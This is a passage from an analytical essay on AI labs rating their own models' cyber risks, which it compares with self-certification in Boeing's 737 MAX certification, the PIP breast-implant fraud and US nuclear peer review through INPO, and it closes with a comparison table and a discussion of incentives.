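The older evidence is also a poor guide to the direction of any bias in AI labs' self-certification, because factory owners and drivers always want to pass, while a lab that sells restricted access to its models may not.

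The labs' ratings would be easier to study if an outside evaluator and the lab each rated every new model before seeing the other's answer, and published both ratings. Researchers would then have two ratings of the same model, just as Jiang and colleagues had two ratings of the same bond, and could check whether the lab's ratings moved away from the evaluator's as the lab's security sales grew. With only a few models a year this would take time, but each disagreement would be worth investigating on its own.

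## Case histories from aircraft, breast implants and nuclear power

In June 2013, Boeing employees met to decide how to describe new flight-control software on the 737 MAX. According to their minutes, if they emphasised it as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". Such records show how money affects judgment inside one organisation, which adds detail to the average effects that studies can measure across thousands of car inspections or bond ratings.

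### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), leaves much of the checking of a new aircraft to its manufacturer. The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. At Boeing, for example, these employees are paid by the company and work beside colleagues trying to finish the aircraft on time.

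The fullest account of how this worked on the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. If a sensor showed the aircraft pitching up too steeply, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. In October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 another set it off four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight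 from Addis Ababa. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Neither Boeing nor the FAA had classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny. At the 2013 meeting, Boeing employees chose to present it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that earlier 737s already had. An employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan, and the committee's staff found no evidence that this employee told the FAA about the plan.

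Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement for the 737 MAX. Airlines already had many pilots qualified on the previous 737, and the MAX would be cheaper for them if those pilots could switch without simulator training. Boeing's chief project engineer called this a "design objective". In a 2011 contract, Boeing also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required the training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. The loan contracts that made credit rating agencies reluctant to downgrade a borrower worked in much the same way, because they also attached a financial cost to one particular judgment.

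The 2013 description of MCAS may have been defensible when Boeing's employees agreed on it. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, MCAS began as a relatively benign system for certain high-speed turns. In March 2016 Boeing gave it more power to move the tail at low speed, but did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. An AI lab could make a similar mistake by rating an early version of a model and not retesting the model after improving it.

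### What the FAA did not know

Boeing had a warning as early as November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator. FAA guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. The test pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents.

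Hours after Boeing's managers approved the 2016 redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

In 2015 one of Boeing's authorised employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activations. Colleagues dismissed the 2016 concerns, which did not reach the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the authorised employees who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later told the committee he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could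 activate repeatedly.

Boeing's commercial goal could therefore affect the aircraft's certification without anyone falsifying a test. One group chose a convenient description, another did not revisit it, and the people with doubts had no safe and direct way to take them to the regulator. The committee's staff acknowledge that the authorised employees sometimes stayed silent without breaking FAA rules.

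The minutes are also direct evidence of motive, which nobody has produced for an AI lab's rating. But they became public only after two crashes and a congressional investigation, more than six years after the meeting. If a similar record existed at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, outsiders would have little chance of seeing it without powers like those of Congress to demand documents.

### Capture, thin staffing or both

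The committee's staff blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA". The case for capture is mixed by Carpenter and Moss's standard. An agency's ignorance of a redesign doesn't show that it serves the industry. The better evidence is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for example over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787.

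The Joint Authorities Technical Review put more weight on ordinary weaknesses. It considered delegation common worldwide and not unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists, some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the MAX, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The team also heard of undue pressure on the authorised employees.

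The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the rules required close attention only to the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected. The team also found that this approach worked for individual changes but missed their cumulative effects. Baseline drift could lead AI labs to miss cumulative effects in the same way.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that Boeing's arrangements did not make the authorised employees independent enough. The MAX case is a warning about laws such as California's SB 53, because a company can follow a procedure and still produce a dangerous product if the procedure does not require anyone to ask the right question.

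Independence from the manufacturer was not enough to prevent the second crash either. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash followed three months later. The FAA didn't sell aircraft, but grounding a new model would have been costly and embarrassing, and the agency said it lacked the data to justify doing so.

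### The 2020 reform and Boeing's restored powers

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but changed the rules for the employees who carry it out. The law forbids putting undue pressure on them or giving them conflicting work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Supervisors who do so can face civil penalties, Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* reports. The FAA must also approve these employees directly and appoint safety advisers to stay in contact with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The legal notes on CustomsMobile show that Congress removed an instruction for the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's procedures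 manual. Congress also added a section on disclosing safety-critical information.

These changes address what went wrong with MCAS more directly than a general ban on conflicts of interest would. An employee who doubts a design now has a named contact at the regulator and some legal protection. AI labs' safety staff could benefit from a similar arrangement, although the US has no AI regulator with the FAA's powers.

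Boeing has since regained another delegated power, the right to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft as they leave the factory. The FAA took this over for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 29, 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) returned the power in full from July 20, 2026, because it had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own.

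Having Boeing and the FAA certify jets in alternating weeks was a sensible way to test a self-certifier, and AI regulators could copy it. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA would compare the results. The trial shows that Boeing's staff could match government inspectors while the company was trying to win back the power to self-certify, but we can't infer from it how they will behave in five years. Boeing also has more to gain from quick approvals as output grows. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month, and it has since gradually raised the limit to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

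These certificates would not have stopped the MCAS crashes either, because they confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate, and MCAS was part of the approved design. The equivalent for an AI lab would be checking that every copy of a model has the promised safeguards, but not whether those safeguards were adequate.

### The certifier that never tested an implant

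Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women before regulators stopped it in 2010. It had told its certifier that it used an approved medical silicone, but filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial one.

Under European law, the maker of the implants hired a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products. The maker did not need a government agency's approval before sale. PIP chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking the product. That approval let PIP put the CE mark on its implants and sell them across the European Union.

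Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect the company's business records or order tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that employees hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. French surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and in March 2010 government inspectors found the unapproved silicone at the factory. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

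A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body, or certifier, had to do. In February 2017 the EU court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps to investigate if they had evidence that a product might break the rules. It left the rules on when certifiers had to compensate patients to national law. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim because it found no sign that TÜV had had cause for suspicion. In another case in 2020, it accepted that patients could in principle hold a certifier liable.

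French courts were harder on TÜV. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a ruling in the company's favour, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent. TÜV said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. It also maintained that it had done what the law required.

The case is weak evidence that fees corrupt certifiers, because none of these rulings depended on TÜV overlooking the fraud to keep a client. It is better evidence that narrow duties limit what certifiers catch. A certifier that examines documents will find honest mistakes, but it can do little about a company that writes one thing and makes another. The fee still matters, because a certifier that competes for clients has little reason to do expensive work that the law does not require.

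The EU rewrote the rules in its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021. Certifiers must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, they must test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities bought with the number of finished products. If TÜV had made that comparison, it might have noticed that PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the implants it sold.

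The regulation also forbids a manufacturer to apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment, and it requires certifiers to tell one another when a manufacturer withdraws an application. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. These rules make it harder to shop for a lenient certifier, but the manufacturer still chooses the certifier and pays the fee.

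For AI, the closest equivalent to a surprise visit is to test the version of a model that customers use, through an ordinary account. The UK's AI Security Institute could not verify OpenAI's final protections on GPT-5.5 because of a configuration problem. So even a capable tester may examine something different from what goes on sale, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI substituted anything.

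### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

US nuclear power has the most encouraging history of self-policing. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny told the industry to set higher safety standards and arrange independent evaluations. That December, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

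INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators at work, look for weaknesses and rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The institute shares the results with chief executives at a closed meeting, according to Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A chief executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face the people whose companies would suffer if it failed.

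After Three Mile Island, the industry expected that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. Congress had also required the owners of every reactor to contribute if damage from an accident exceeded the insurance on the plant involved. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. The insurer that the operators jointly own requires INPO membership and considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs an operator money even without an accident.

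Unlike INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after finding that operators had slept in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. Its peer pressure worked only after the shutdown, when its president wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors and the company's chief executive soon left.

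Many scholars of regulation consider INPO a success, and in 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that the oil industry create a similar body. The average US reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year around 1980 and less than once a year by the 2000s. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience and some troubled plants closed.

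In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. INPO's evaluations had not prevented this. Public regulators can give way to commercial interests too. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and the NRC's own inspector general concluded that the cost to the company had influenced that decision.

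INPO's secrecy has drawn the most criticism. INPO does not publish its ratings or plant reports, so people who live near a reactor cannot learn how the industry's own inspectors judge it. A project of Public Citizen, the consumer group that criticised the AI companies' August letter, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential. The industry argues that operators speak more frankly when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That is plausible, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient.

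### How AI labs compare

The table shows the arrangements for Boeing and PIP at the time of their failures, and for nuclear operators and AI labs today.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | PIP implants | US nuclear power | AI labs' cyber ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The FAA | The EU | The NRC sets legal requirements, and INPO sets higher standards | Each lab |
| Who applies it | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and FAA engineers | TÜV, which PIP chose | INPO teams and NRC inspectors | Each lab, sometimes with outside testers |
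| Who pays | Boeing pays its employees, and the public funds the FAA | PIP | Operators pay INPO dues and compulsory NRC fees | The lab, while taxpayers fund government testers |
| Who bears the loss | Passengers and their families, then Boeing and airlines | Patients and health services, since PIP went bankrupt | People near the plant, and all operators through shared insurance | Mainly the victims of attacks, and the lab if someone traces the harm to it |
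| Who can overrule | The FAA | National health regulators | The NRC | The European Commission in the EU, but no dedicated regulator in the US |

AI labs have more control over their standards than any of the older companies had. Boeing could influence how the FAA saw MCAS, but it could not rewrite the FAA's rules the way a lab can rewrite its own framework. Labs publish much more about their judgments than INPO does, and the public can often compare those judgments with outside testers' reports.

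The comparison is weakest for AI labs' security business. A lab's security products become more valuable as AI attacks spread, even when the attackers use a competitor's model, whereas Boeing has no comparable product to sell after a crash. To use invented figures, suppose criminals use one lab's model in an attack that costs that lab 100, and that lab and its two rivals then each gain 30 in extra security sales from the resulting alarm. That lab loses 70 overall, while each rival gains 30. Nuclear operators would all lose after an accident, so they have a financial reason to police one another that AI labs may lack.

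Regulation could give the two rivals a reason to care about the first lab's safeguards. If the same attack led to restrictions that cost every lab 50, each rival would lose 20 overall. The rivals' interest in those safeguards therefore depends partly on whether they expect to gain more from new customers after an attack than they would lose from new rules.

A plane crash is also easier to trace to its cause than a cyberattack. Investigators recovered flight data from both MAX aircraft and traced the crashes to the same system within months.

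### When industry self-policing has held

Besides their shared losses, INPO's members had the advantage that they mostly didn't compete for customers. When they founded it, most were regional monopolies that sold electricity at prices set by state regulators, so a company could show a distant utility its weaknesses without losing customers to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to sell to the same banks and governments. Each would hesitate to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model, although the labs could hire inspectors who work for none of them.

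Operating a commercial reactor in the US also required a licence, so every operator joined and none could undercut the rest by leaving. An AI club could not bind developers in other countries or control models that people had already downloaded.

INPO's inspectors also had time to learn what a well-run plant looks like, because reactors change slowly. But a cyber test that separates strong models from weak ones may be useless a year later, as OpenAI found with its capture-the-flag challenges. AI inspectors would have to keep developing new tests.

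Self-policing has done much worse where poor performers face no penalty. The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, in 1988, after a leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members were reducing their pollution no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. Chemical companies also feared for their shared reputation, but that fear alone was not enough to make members improve faster than non-members.

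AI labs have begun to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, but its published guidance is a much weaker check than an inspection that produces a rating. Insurers could come closest to replicating INPO's insurance terms by charging a lab more, or refusing to cover it, after a poor independent review. Large security customers could also require such a review in their contracts.
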